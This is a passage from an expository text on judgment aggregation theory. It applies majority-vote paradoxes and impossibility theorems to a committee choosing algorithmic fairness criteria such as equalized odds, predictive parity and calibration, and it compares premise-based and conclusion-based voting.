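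Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, represent such disputes in a general way by treating the constraint itself as another question on the agenda. In their example, experts estimate productivity per worker, the number of workers and a country's total output. The experts normally agree that total output is the product of the other two figures. If some thought it was the sum, the model would include an extra variable equal to 1 for "product" and 2 for "sum", and an expert would count as consistent if their figures fit the constraint they chose. "Base rates differ" plays the same role on the fairness agenda, and adding it turns a conflict between two criteria into a minimal inconsistent set of three propositions.

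Voting on facts and norms together can produce inconsistent results in other fields too. In Dietrich and List's example of a three-member government, separate majorities believe that a certain country has no weapons of mass destruction, that the government should act against it if and only if it has such weapons, and that the government should act. Rejecting any one of these judgments would restore consistency. But a vote does not change whether the country has weapons or whether the base rates a fairness committee is considering are equal, so it is sensible to examine the data before voting.

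If the evidence convinces member 1 that base rates differ, member 1 must give up one of the two criteria. If member 1 gives up calibration, equalized odds passes 2–1 and calibration fails 1–2. Giving up equalized odds reverses the result. Member 1's choice therefore decides which criterion passes, and the committee's rule is consistent in either case.

Members who argue about base rates may really disagree about which outcome the tool should predict. If one is thinking of new arrests and another of new offences, better arrest statistics would not resolve their disagreement.

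A committee can also reach a contradiction when it asks for estimates instead of a yes or no, for example if three members estimate the base rates and the committee takes the median of each column.

| | Base rate in group A | Base rate in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Member 2 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Member 3 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Median | 40% | 30% | 0 points |

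The committee's estimates differ by ten points, but its estimate of the difference is zero. Averaging would remove this inconsistency, since the average difference is also ten points, but the committee would then accept a difference that two of its three members deny. Averaging also fails when the quantities are linked by multiplication. In Dietrich and List's economic example, the average estimates of productivity and employment imply an output of 3,090 billion euros, while the average estimate of output is about 3,016 billion. Chouldechova's identity contains products and ratios, so a committee that averaged its members' preferred values for each rate would usually get a combination of rates that no tool can have.

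### Members who do not know of the conflict

A member may also accept an inconsistent list without realizing it. Each criterion sounds reasonable by itself, and the wording of "equal false positive rates" doesn't suggest a conflict with predictive parity. Specialists can make mistakes too, as Kilbertus did with Chouldechova's identity.

The counting argument fails once members can be inconsistent, even when only two criteria conflict. Suppose four of nine members want only predictive parity, four want only equalized odds, and one wants both. Each criterion passes 5–4, so one uninformed member can produce an incoherent rule. If all nine are uninformed, the committee may unanimously adopt criteria that cannot all be met, and no quota can prevent this.

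Most of the theory sets such cases aside by assuming that every member is consistent. List does not claim that this is realistic, but he points out that it makes group inconsistency less likely, and that any inconsistency that remains cannot be caused by members whose own judgments are inconsistent.

To prevent this, someone can show the committee a confusion table for its own population before the vote and let members try to satisfy all the criteria at once. If only two criteria conflict, this solves the problem completely. Each member drops at least one of them, so by the overlap argument the two cannot both pass.

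With three criteria, telling members about the conflict may not prevent an incoherent result. Suppose nine members initially support equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity. After a briefing on Chouldechova's identity, each gives up the criterion they value least. Two drop equal false positive rates, three drop equal false negative rates and four drop predictive parity. Each member's views are now consistent, but the committee still adopts all three criteria by majority vote, as in the nine-member example above.

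Tallies can help a chair tell these situations apart. If three criteria that conflict as a trio receive *a*, *b* and *c* votes from *n* members, at least *a* + *b* + *c* − 2*n* members voted for all three. In the committee of nine, this minimum is 7 + 6 + 5 − 18 = 0, so the members may all be consistent. If each criterion had passed 8–1, at least six members would have voted for all three. The chair could then ask them whether they think base rates differ. Members who don't think so need to see the data, and the rest need to see the arithmetic showing that the three criteria conflict when base rates differ.

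Neither will persuade a member who opposes the tool altogether. Such a member has good reason to vote for every criterion, because a rule that no useful tool can satisfy keeps them all out of the courtroom. These votes are inconsistent as requirements for a non-trivial tool, but the member may understand the mathematics well.

### When every criterion fails

The committee can also accept too few criteria. If a law or earlier decision obliges it to adopt at least one, but its three members each want a different one, every criterion fails by two votes to one.

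| | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates | Predictive parity | At least one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

Each of the three criteria fails by a vote of 1–2, although all three members agree that the rule must contain one. Rejecting every criterion would be consistent if the rule could contain none, but it contradicts the requirement that the members accepted.

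Counting rejections shows that majorities can reject all three rivals even when every member accepts the obligation. Each member who accepts it rejects at most two rivals, so *n* members can supply up to 2*n* rejections, and majorities against all three need more than 1.5*n*. If there are only two rivals and every member accepts at least one, majorities cannot reject both, because those majorities would share a member who rejects both.

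That protection disappears when members also disagree about whether any criterion is necessary. A fairness committee can then face the same problem as the court in Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal, where a majority would reverse the conviction but no single ground for reversal has majority support. Suppose one of three members wanted equalized odds, one wanted predictive parity and one wanted no criterion. The committee would vote 2–1 that the tool needs a fairness criterion, but it would also vote 2–1 against equalized odds and 2–1 against predictive parity.

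The overloaded rule in the committee of nine blocks every useful tool, whereas an empty rule may let a tool into use with no fairness requirement, unless the law forbids its use until the committee has chosen. Members who expect an empty rule may also vote for their second choice to avoid it. If enough do so, every criterion can pass and the rule becomes overloaded. For example, if the three members above each add a different second choice, all three criteria pass 2–1.

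### How often incoherence arises

When three criteria conflict only as a trio, three consistent members can still produce an incoherent list by accepting each criterion in a separate majority vote. Each criterion needs two votes, for a total of six, and a consistent member can approve at most two criteria. Every member must therefore approve exactly two, and each must leave out a different one. There are six ways to assign the three omissions to the members.

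How common these six cases are depends on which sets of criteria the members might accept. If each member picks two criteria at random, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely combinations, and 6 of them (22 percent) are incoherent. If members may accept any consistent set, including a single criterion or none, each has seven options, and 6 of the 343 combinations (1.7 percent) are incoherent.

List's calculations for the doctrinal paradox provide a case in between. Applied to fairness, the two premises are the halves of equalized odds, and members are assumed to accept predictive parity exactly when they do not accept both halves. Each member then has four possible views: equalized odds, predictive parity with either half, or predictive parity alone. If all four are equally likely, which List calls an "impartial culture", 6 of the 64 combinations of three members' views (9 percent) are incoherent.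 The table also shows how the three cases change in larger groups whose members choose independently.

| Equally likely views | 3 members | 9 members | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three pairs of criteria | 22% | 57% | Close to 100% |
| The four views in List's model | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| All seven consistent sets | 1.7% | 1.1% | Close to 0% |

By the law of large numbers, the share of votes for a criterion in a large group approaches the probability that a member accepts it. If members pick pairs at random, each criterion's expected support is two thirds, so all three almost certainly pass. Each criterion belongs to three of the seven consistent sets, so if all seven are equally likely, its expected support is 43 percent and all three almost certainly fail. In List's model, each half of equalized odds has an expected support of exactly 50 percent, so each passes about half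 the time. The two votes are independent and predictive parity almost always passes, so all three criteria pass about a quarter of the time.

In a large group, a small change in opinion can greatly change the chance of an inconsistent result. List compares two populations in which 20 percent of people accept only the first premise and 20 percent accept only the second. In one population, 49 percent accept both premises, and in the other 51 percent do. With three members, the chance of inconsistency is about 12 percent in either population. With 1,001 members, it is 74 percent in the first and 26 percent in the second, and as the groups grow further, these chances approach 100 and 0 percent. In the fairness version, the result depends on whether slightly less or slightly more than half the public supports equalized odds as a whole. If more than half does, predictive parity fails to win a majority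 and the conflict disappears.

If a population divided like the committee of nine, a panel of three drawn at random from it would adopt an incoherent list about 20 percent of the time. A very large panel would almost always do so, because more than half the population supports each of the three criteria.

A group can accept an inconsistent set even when its members are well informed. List supposes that each premise has a correct answer, which members find independently with a probability above one half. If there are two premises, both true, and this probability is below about 71 percent, inconsistency becomes almost certain as the group grows. At 60 percent, for example, each premise wins 60 percent of the votes, but only 36 percent of members accept both. With three true premises, the limit rises to about 79 percent. If at least one premise is false, or if members are more reliable than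 the limit, the chance of inconsistency falls towards zero. Applying this to fairness criteria also requires assuming that there are correct answers about which criteria to adopt, which many people would dispute.

The result also assumes that a member's judgments on the two premises are independent. List notes that a strong connection between them makes inconsistency much rarer. Such a connection is plausible for fairness criteria. A member who thinks of equalized odds as a single idea, that the tool should make mistakes equally often in each group, will accept both halves or neither. If all members thought this way, splitting the item would do no harm, because the two halves would receive the same votes.

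The probability of an incoherent result also depends on what "equally likely" means. List's later article, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, also considers an "impartial anonymous culture", in which every possible division of the group among the views is equally likely, regardless of who holds which view. Three members can divide among the three pairs of criteria in ten ways, and the result is incoherent only when each member holds a different pair. The probability therefore falls from 22 to 10 percent, although both assumptions seem to be neutral ways of describing ignorance.

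Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, try to avoid choosing a single distribution, noting that the impartial culture has been widely criticized as unrealistic. In their model, each member may have different probabilities of holding the various views, and an imaginary adversary chooses these probabilities from a permitted range to make the paradox as likely as possible. Members' views are then drawn independently according to these probabilities. Under mild conditions, the probability of the paradox follows one of four patterns as the group grows: it is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or does not shrink. In the square-root case, a group a hundred times as large has about a tenth of the risk. The theorem covers any number of premises and any quotas, but the pattern depends on the permitted range.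 Liu and Xia point out that there is little data on this, because many bodies that make such decisions, such as courts, meet rarely and keep their members' views private.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare because, as List observes, many procedures hide it. A committee that votes only on a finished package never learns whether separate votes would have produced a different list. Experience with a better-known voting paradox, the majority cycle, offers little reassurance either. In a cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. List finds that if members are slightly better than chance at recognizing the right answer, these cycles almost disappear in large electorates, whereas under a comparable assumption the doctrinal paradox becomes almost certain when both premises are true.

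List also cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three related environmental propositions on the California ballot in 1990. Voters accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 percent of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. The result shows that separate majorities in a real election can produce a combination that few voters chose. It was not incoherent, because the three propositions did not contradict one another, and List offers it only as anecdotal evidence.

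## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Majority voting is only one way to combine votes on fairness criteria. A committee could also demand more votes for some criteria than for others, give some members more weight, or leave part of the list to a subcommittee. The impossibility theorems of judgment aggregation cover all such rules. Each theorem starts from a few conditions that a committee might want its rule to meet. For certain agendas, either no rule meets them all or only a dictatorship does, in which the group always adopts the views of one fixed member.

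### The conditions

A profile is a list of judgment sets, one for each member. In the table, *J*₁, …, *J*ₙ and *K*₁, …, *K*ₙ are two profiles and *F* is the aggregation rule. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ¬ means "not" and ⇔ means "if and only if".

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of complete and consistent views | *F* is defined for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets |
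| Collective rationality | The group's views are always complete and consistent | *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) is complete and consistent |
| Anonymity | It does not matter which member holds which views | *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) = *F*(*K*₁, …, *K*ₙ) if the second profile reorders the first |
| Independence | The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on members' verdicts on that proposition | If *p* ∈ *J*ᵢ ⇔ *p* ∈ *K*ᵢ for every member *i*, then *p* ∈ *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) ⇔ *p* ∈ *F*(*K*₁, …, *K*ₙ) |
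| Systematicity | Independence, with the same standard for every proposition | If *p* ∈ *J*ᵢ ⇔ *q* ∈ *K*ᵢ for every *i*, then *p* ∈ *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) ⇔ *q* ∈ *F*(*K*₁, …, *K*ₙ) |
| Unbiasedness | The same standard for accepting a proposition as for rejecting it | If *p* ∈ *J*ᵢ ⇔ ¬*p* ∈ *K*ᵢ for every *i*, then *p* ∈ *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) ⇔ ¬*p* ∈ *F*(*K*₁, …, *K*ₙ) |
| Unanimity preservation | If all members hold the same views, the group adopts them | *F*(*J*, …, *J*) = *J* |

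With an odd number of members, majority voting meets all of these conditions except the consistency part of collective rationality. Systematicity is the most demanding of the conditions on how a rule responds to votes. A committee violates it by requiring five votes for equal false positive rates and seven for predictive parity. Requiring seven votes out of nine for every criterion also violates it, because the agenda includes each criterion's negation, which then needs only three votes.

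### List and Pettit's theorem

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves the first theorem. If an agenda contains two separate propositions and their conjunction, no rule satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity together. Equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equalized odds form such an agenda.

A single profile is enough to prove this for nine members. Four accept both halves of equalized odds, one accepts only equal false positive rates, one accepts only equal false negative rates, and three accept neither. Exactly five members then accept each of these propositions:

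- the rule should require equal false positive rates;
- the rule should require equal false negative rates;
- the rule should not require equalized odds.

Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it, and the same number is enough for every proposition. Suppose five members support each of three propositions: that the first half of a fairness criterion be required, that the second half be required, and that the whole not be required. The group's judgments are inconsistent whether or not five votes are enough. If they are, the group accepts all three propositions and so requires both halves but not the whole. If they are not, it rejects all three and so requires the whole but neither half.

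For any odd group of 2*m* + 1 members, with *m* at least 1, the same argument works if *m* members accept both halves, one accepts only the first, one accepts only the second and *m* − 1 accept neither. If an even group splits equally over a proposition, the proposition and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

Dropping anonymity does not help much. According to a later theorem by Pauly and van Hees, which List reports, only dictatorships satisfy the remaining conditions on these agendas.

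### Which agendas force a dictatorship

Mongin sees little to recommend systematicity except that many voting rules satisfy it. Later theorems mostly replace it with independence, and their results then depend heavily on how the propositions on the agenda are connected.

One proposition conditionally entails another if the first, together with other propositions on the agenda, implies the second. These added propositions must be consistent with the first proposition and also with the negation of the second. In the contract case, "there was a valid contract" conditionally entails "the defendant is liable", because it implies liability when combined with "there was a breach". An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other, including the negations.

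The contract case is path-connected only if the judges vote on the law. If they take it as given, no chain leads from "there was no valid contract" to "there was a valid contract", since the negative findings imply only other negative findings. Mongin shows that the agenda becomes path-connected if the judges also vote on the proposition that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and a breach. The chain then has two steps. First, a judge who denies both this proposition and the contract's validity must find the defendant liable, because denying an "if and only if" means that exactly one side is true. Second, liability and that proposition together imply a valid contract.

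Call a set of members a winning coalition for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever they all support it and everyone else opposes it. Suppose that *p* conditionally entails *q*, that everyone accepts the helping propositions, and that a winning coalition for *p* accepts both *p* and *q* while everyone else rejects both. The group accepts the helping propositions, by unanimity preservation and independence, and it also accepts *p*. Together these entail *q*, so the group must accept *q*, though only the coalition supports it. By independence, the group accepts *q* in every other profile where exactly the coalition supports it, so the coalition is also winning for *q*. On a path-connected agenda, chains of conditional entailments link every proposition to every other, so a coalition that wins for one proposition wins for all of them.

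The next table gives the main theorems for groups of three or more. They all assume universal domain and collective rationality. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2005) uses systematicity and independence. *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2005) uses unbiasedness, which is much weaker than systematicity. List restates the other results, which are by Dokow and Holzman and by Nehring and Puppe. Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to drop it.

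| Further conditions on the rule | Agendas on which only dictatorships remain | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity and unanimity preservation | Agendas with a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions that meet the even-number condition | Dietrich and List |
| Unbiasedness and unanimity preservation | The same agendas, if they do not split into two logically unconnected parts | Dietrich and List |
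| Independence and unanimity preservation | Path-connected agendas that meet the even-number condition | Dokow and Holzman |
| Independence, unanimity preservation and monotonicity | Path-connected agendas | Nehring and Puppe |

An agenda meets the even-number condition if it has a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its propositions are replaced by their negations. The condition excludes agendas whose only connectives are "not" and "if and only if". On those agendas, a group gets consistent results if it picks three members and accepts whatever an odd number of them accept. All the fairness ballots below meet the condition.

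These theorems are exact, so any agenda without the listed properties allows a non-dictatorial rule that meets the conditions. A committee can therefore find out which rules its ballot allows by listing the ballot's minimal inconsistent sets. Here are those sets for three ballots, assuming that base rates differ and leaving out pairs of a criterion and its negation.

| Ballot | Minimal inconsistent sets |
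|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, predictive parity | All three criteria |
| The same ballot with equalized odds added | All three original criteria; both error-rate criteria without equalized odds; equalized odds without equal false positive rates; equalized odds without equal false negative rates; equalized odds with predictive parity |
| Exactly one of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration | Any two of the criteria; the rejection of all three |

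### Three criteria that cannot all hold

The three criteria on the ballot form a minimal inconsistent set. Negating two of them leaves one accepted and two rejected, which is consistent, so the even-number condition holds. The ballot also does not split into unconnected parts, since any division separates criteria that conflict only when all three are accepted. Every unbiased rule that preserves unanimity is therefore a dictatorship.

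Dietrich and List point out that unbiasedness implies independence. Unbiasedness requires the same standard for a criterion and its negation, and applying this condition twice leads back to the criterion itself. Each criterion therefore has its own fixed winning coalitions. Unbiasedness also means that whenever the members divide into two camps over a criterion, exactly one camp is a winning coalition.

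Suppose a coalition wins for equal false positive rates. Suppose also that its members support that criterion, those outside it support equal false negative rates, and everyone supports predictive parity. The group adopts predictive parity and equal false positive rates, so it must reject equal false negative rates. Those outside the coalition therefore do not win for equal false negative rates, so the coalition does. The same reasoning applies to every pair of criteria, so all three have the same winning coalitions.

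The overlap of two winning coalitions is also a winning coalition. Suppose one coalition supports equal false positive rates, the other supports equal false negative rates, and everyone who is not in both supports predictive parity. No member supports all three criteria. The first two pass, so predictive parity must fail. Only the members in the overlap oppose it, so their position prevails over everyone else's.

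For example, suppose members 1 to 5 and members 5 to 9 of a nine-member committee are both winning coalitions, as under majority voting. Member 5 must then be able to block predictive parity against the other eight. In general, the overlap of any two winning coalitions also wins, so taking overlaps repeatedly leaves a smallest winning coalition that lies inside all the others. This coalition cannot be empty, because a criterion that nobody supports must fail. It also cannot contain more than one person, because either one of its members alone or everyone except that member would then be a winning coalition that leaves out part of it. It therefore has exactly one member, who decides every criterion.

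In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) use a version of the idea that a proposition and its negation should be treated alike. They derive dictatorship from it for judgments about what must or may be true, on agendas quite unlike these ballots.

If the committee gives up unbiasedness but keeps independence, it has other options, because this ballot is not path-connected. Accepting two criteria forces the group to reject the third, but rejecting a criterion never forces it to accept another, so no chain of conditional entailments leads from a rejection to an acceptance. A coalition that can block a criterion may therefore be unable to get one accepted.

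For example, a committee of nine can require at least seven votes to adopt a criterion. Seven is more than two thirds of nine, so by the earlier counting argument the three criteria can never all pass. This rule satisfies independence, anonymity, unanimity preservation and collective rationality, but it is biased towards leaving criteria out.

### Adding equalized odds as a separate item

Suppose the drafter keeps the three criteria and adds equalized odds as a fourth item. Members could already support equalized odds by voting for both error-rate criteria, but listing it separately greatly reduces the choice of rules. The seven-vote rule no longer works. If five members accept both error-rate criteria, two accept only equal false positive rates and two accept only equal false negative rates, each error-rate criterion passes 7–2. Equalized odds gets only five votes and fails, although the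 committee has just adopted both of its parts.

The table of minimal inconsistent sets shows that equalized odds implies both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and that either of these implies equalized odds if the other is accepted. All three criteria must therefore have the same winning coalitions. If one coalition wins for equal false positive rates and another for equal false negative rates, it may be that only the members of both support equalized odds, so their overlap must also be a winning coalition.

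Adding members to a winning coalition cannot make it lose either. If the original coalition supports equalized odds and the extra members support only equal false positive rates, the group adopts equalized odds and so must also adopt equal false positive rates, which the whole enlarged coalition supports. As a result, the group adopts any of these three items exactly when every member of a fixed set, the oligarchs, supports it, so each oligarch has a veto.

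Nehring and Puppe prove a general version of this result for monotone rules. When a decision is equivalent to the conjunction of its criteria, every independent rule is oligarchic, and unanimity is the only anonymous one.

Predictive parity is partly exempt from this restriction, because a coalition that supports it needs to include only one oligarch. If all nine members are oligarchs, any group of supporters meets that requirement, so the committee can decide predictive parity by majority and the other three items by unanimity. Given the members' views, predictive parity then passes 5–4 and the other three items fail, including equal false positive rates, which seven members support.

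This ballot is not path-connected either. Rejecting equal false positive rates implies rejecting equalized odds. Rejecting equalized odds while accepting equal false positive rates implies rejecting equal false negative rates. But no chain that starts with a rejection ends in an acceptance, so the result is a set of vetoes and not necessarily a dictatorship.

The vetoes also depend on the exact equivalence between equalized odds and its two parts. Nehring and Puppe study decisions for which the criteria are not both necessary and sufficient. Suppose a nine-member hospital board votes on two criteria and on whether to approve a tool. If the board regards the criteria as necessary but not sufficient, majority voting on all three questions is consistent, since everyone who votes to approve also accepts both criteria. If it regards them as jointly sufficient but not necessary, it can decide approval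 by majority and require seven votes for each criterion. Whenever both criteria pass, at least five members accept both and therefore vote to approve. No member has a veto in either case. A committee that defines equalized odds as the two error-rate criteria together cannot avoid vetoes in these ways.

### Exactly one criterion

A law may require a committee to choose one criterion from demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. When these criteria are applied to scores and the first two must hold at every threshold, no useful tool can satisfy any two of them if base rates differ between groups. Under such a law, only three judgment sets are consistent, each accepting one criterion and rejecting the other two.

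The conditional entailments on this ballot form a loop through all six propositions:

1. Accepting demographic parity implies rejecting equalized odds.
2. Rejecting equalized odds implies accepting calibration, if the group also rejects demographic parity.
3. Accepting calibration implies rejecting demographic parity.
4. Rejecting demographic parity implies accepting equalized odds, if the group also rejects calibration.
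5. Accepting equalized odds implies rejecting calibration.
6. Rejecting calibration implies accepting demographic parity, if the group also rejects equalized odds.

The ballot is therefore path-connected. It also meets the even-number condition, because accepting both demographic parity and equalized odds is inconsistent but rejecting both is consistent. Dokow and Holzman's theorem implies that any rule that satisfies independence and preserves unanimity is a dictatorship, so special majorities, weighted votes and vetoes shared among several members all fail.

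Majority voting can be inconsistent here because the law obliges the committee to choose one criterion, while the arithmetic of base rates limits which criteria it can accept together. If the committee could also choose none, every minimal inconsistent set would have two members, and majority voting would be consistent.

A similar obligation has the same effect on the three-criterion ballot. If the committee must adopt at least one of equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity, it can neither accept all three nor reject all three. Exactly the same constraint applies to the judgments "*x* is better than *y*", "*y* is better than *z*" and "*z* is better than *x*" in a ranking of three options, because accepting all three or rejecting all three produces a cycle.

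Arrow's theorem applies to such rankings. If a rule always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options only by how members rank that pair, it is a dictatorship. Dietrich and List derived the version for rankings without ties from their own theorem on judgment aggregation.

Dietrich and List note that, for rankings, every problem on which majority voting can fail is also subject to Arrow's theorem. This is not true of judgment aggregation. On the three-criterion ballot without the obligation, for example, majority voting can fail but other independent rules work.

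### What each escape gives up

To avoid these results, a committee must change the ballot or give up one of the conditions.

| Condition given up | What becomes possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Majority voting, if members' views fit a suitable pattern | The committee has no answer when they do not |
| Completeness, while still accepting everything that its judgments imply | Adopting whatever a fixed group of members agrees on | Vetoes, and questions left open |
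| Completeness, with consistency as the only requirement | A special majority both to accept and to reject | Many questions left open |
| Unbiasedness | A higher bar for adopting a criterion than for leaving it out | A bias against adopting criteria, and no help if one is compulsory |
| Independence | Deriving some verdicts from others, or choosing a whole list at once | Members may gain by voting insincerely |
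| Unanimity preservation | A fixed answer, such as always choosing calibration | The votes do not matter |

List reports that dropping completeness often achieves little. If the group must still accept whatever follows from its other judgments, the theorems in the independence rows of the earlier table remain almost unchanged, except that they lead to oligarchies instead of dictatorships. Dropping completeness also lets the group leave a criterion undecided, which is of limited use to a designer who has to know whether the tool must meet it.

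### When members' views line up

Giving up universal domain means relying on members not to disagree in certain ways. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proposed a condition called unidimensional alignment. A profile satisfies it if the members can be placed in a single left-to-right order so that, for every proposition, all supporters are on one side and all opponents are on the other. The supporters may be on the left for one proposition and on the right for another.

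If an odd number of members can be lined up in this way, majority voting reproduces the views of the member in the middle. A majority on either side of a dividing point must include that member, so a proposition passes exactly when the middle member accepts it. Since this member's views are consistent, the group's views are also consistent.

The committee of nine cannot form such a line, because a line has only two ends and three separate groups would each have to stand together at one of them. These groups are the two opponents of equal false positive rates, the three opponents of equal false negative rates, and the four opponents of predictive parity.

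A small change of opinion would make an alignment possible. If the two members who want equal false negative rates and predictive parity give up equal false negative rates, the committee can line up as follows.

| | 4 members on the left | 3 members in the middle | 2 members on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal false negative rates | Yes | No | No |
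| Predictive parity | No | Yes | Yes |

The line runs from members concerned only with error rates, on the left, to members concerned only with what a flag means, on the right. The fifth member from the left wants equal false positive rates and predictive parity, and majorities of 7–2 and 5–4 adopt exactly these two criteria.

Alignment is sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary. List describes a broader condition, value restriction, under which every minimal inconsistent set contains two propositions that no member accepts together. In the committee of nine, at least one member accepts both criteria in each pair, so value restriction fails as well. It would hold if no member accepted both equal false negative rates and predictive parity.

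Both conditions are hard for a well-informed fairness committee to meet. If every member accepts exactly two of the three criteria, each condition holds only if some criterion has unanimous support. Otherwise each criterion has at least one opponent, so all three pairs occur. List suggests that some groups are naturally arranged along a political or ideological line, and that discussion may bring others closer to one. Discussion might do this for a fairness committee if members came to see the choice as one between equal error rates and a flag that means the same thing for every group. But wrongly flagging people, failing to flag people who should be flagged, and misleading the official who reads the flag are three different harms, and members' views on them may not fall along a single line.

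### Whether independence is worth keeping

Independence prevents a committee from considering whether a criterion conflicts with others that have majority support. Six of the nine members support equal false negative rates. Suppose nobody supported predictive parity, while the votes on the two error-rate criteria stayed the same. Equal false negative rates would then conflict with nothing the committee wanted, and adopting them 6–3 would be unremarkable. Under independence, the committee must reach the same verdict in the actual situation, where predictive parity also has a majority. The same argument applies to the other two criteria, so if a majority is enough to adopt each one when it conflicts with nothing the committee wants, all three must be adopted when they do conflict. The seven-vote rule avoids this only by rejecting equal false negative rates in both situations.

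Dietrich and List raise a similar objection in their 2026 article. If the value of one variable depends on two others, members' opinions about those two seem relevant to the group's verdict on it. In the fairness case, a member may vote against predictive parity because they think it unimportant, or because they value it but prefer two criteria that exclude it. A rule that uses only the votes on predictive parity treats these members alike.

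Nehring and Puppe defend independence where any combination of answers to the criteria is possible. Every combination is possible when the ballot contains only the two error-rate criteria. Adding predictive parity makes one combination impossible, so the defence no longer applies to the full set of criteria.

A stronger reason to keep independence is that it discourages insincere voting. Suppose three members each want a different pair of criteria, and their rule drops predictive parity whenever all three criteria win a majority. If everyone votes honestly, the committee adopts the two error-rate criteria. The member who wants equal false positive rates and predictive parity can give up the first to save the second. If that member votes against equal false positive rates, that criterion fails 1–2, the other two pass, and the committee adopts both.

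Any rule that violates independence can be manipulated, meaning that a member can sometimes bring the group's verdict on some question closer to their own view by misreporting their views. List reports that a rule for yes/no questions is immune to this manipulation exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity. Dietrich and List extend part of this result to questions with many possible answers, such as estimates of base rates, where immunity still requires independence and a form of monotonicity.

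They also prove that when three or more questions are linked, as on all three ballots, no immune rule can satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and a condition they call pairwise neutrality. Pairwise neutrality requires that if the group is split between two complete sets of answers, the winning camp would still win if the two camps exchanged answers. The seven-vote rule is immune but violates this condition. If five members want only equal false positive rates and four want no criterion, the four prevail, but they would lose if the two camps exchanged answers.

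Protection against manipulation matters more in some votes than in others. Dietrich and List observe that members will exploit a chance to manipulate the vote only if they know enough about the other votes and care more about the result than about honesty. After weeks of discussion, members of a small fairness committee may know one another's votes quite well, whereas a voter in a referendum usually cannot foresee which insincere vote would help.

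List considers giving up independence arguably the most compelling way out of the impossibility results. For fairness criteria, the case for giving it up is strongest when the committee must choose exactly one, because the only alternative that keeps independence and respects unanimous votes is a dictatorship. On the three-criterion ballot, a committee that worries more about tactical voting than about adopting few requirements has good reason to keep independence and accept a high quota. But it then cannot list equalized odds as a separate item, because that would replace the quota on the error-rate criteria with vetoes.

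## Premise-based and conclusion-based voting compared

A committee that gives up independence can vote on some questions and work out its answers to the others from the results. The judges in the contract case would do this under the premise-based procedure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, members instead vote only on the final question, and the committee takes no position on its components.

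*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) describes these procedures as two ways to avoid the impossibility theorems. Premise-based voting gives some propositions priority over others, while conclusion-based voting shortens the agenda until no linked questions remain. Both keep the group's judgments consistent, but they can lead the same committee to opposite decisions.

### Opposite rules from the same opinions

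In the committee of nine, four members want both error-rate criteria and reject predictive parity. The other five want predictive parity and only one of the error-rate criteria. Every member therefore accepts either equalized odds or predictive parity, but not both.

Suppose the committee treats the two error-rate criteria as premises. Both pass, so the committee adopts equalized odds and has to drop predictive parity, although five of the nine members want predictive parity. If the committee instead votes on equalized odds as a single proposal, the proposal fails 4–5 and predictive parity passes.

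| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the ballot | Equal false positive rates; equal false negative rates | Equalized odds; predictive parity |
| Votes | 7–2 and 6–3 | 4–5 and 5–4 |
| What the rule requires | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
| Criteria left out despite majority support | Predictive parity (5 supporters) | Equal false positive rates (7), equal false negative rates (6) |
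| Members who get exactly the list they want | 4 | 0 |

The choice of voting rule affects the people the tool assesses. In the invented population with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, the premise-based rule permits a tool whose flags are right 80 percent of the time in group A and 50 percent in group B. The conclusion-based rule forbids that tool but permits one that wrongly flags 20 percent of the people without the outcome in group A and 5 percent in group B.

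Neither result clearly represents the members' views better. The premise-based rule gives four members everything they asked for but overrides the other five on predictive parity, the criterion they share. The conclusion-based rule follows those five on predictive parity but leaves out two more popular criteria.

### When the premises are reasons

The premises of equalized odds are the two narrower criteria it consists of. More often, the premises are reasons and the conclusion is what the group should do. Suppose a committee agrees that a bail tool should have equal false positive rates if and only if false positives are the main harm and the outcome labels can be trusted. The labels matter because the false positive rate is the share of people recorded as not reoffending whom the tool flags. If the police overlook many offences in one group, some of its members who appear to be wrongly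 flagged did reoffend.

| | False positives are the main harm | The labels can be trusted | Require equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 members | Yes | No | No |
| 3 members | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Passes 6–3 | Passes 6–3 | Fails 3–6 |

Premise-based voting leads this committee to require the criterion, and conclusion-based voting leads it to leave the criterion out.

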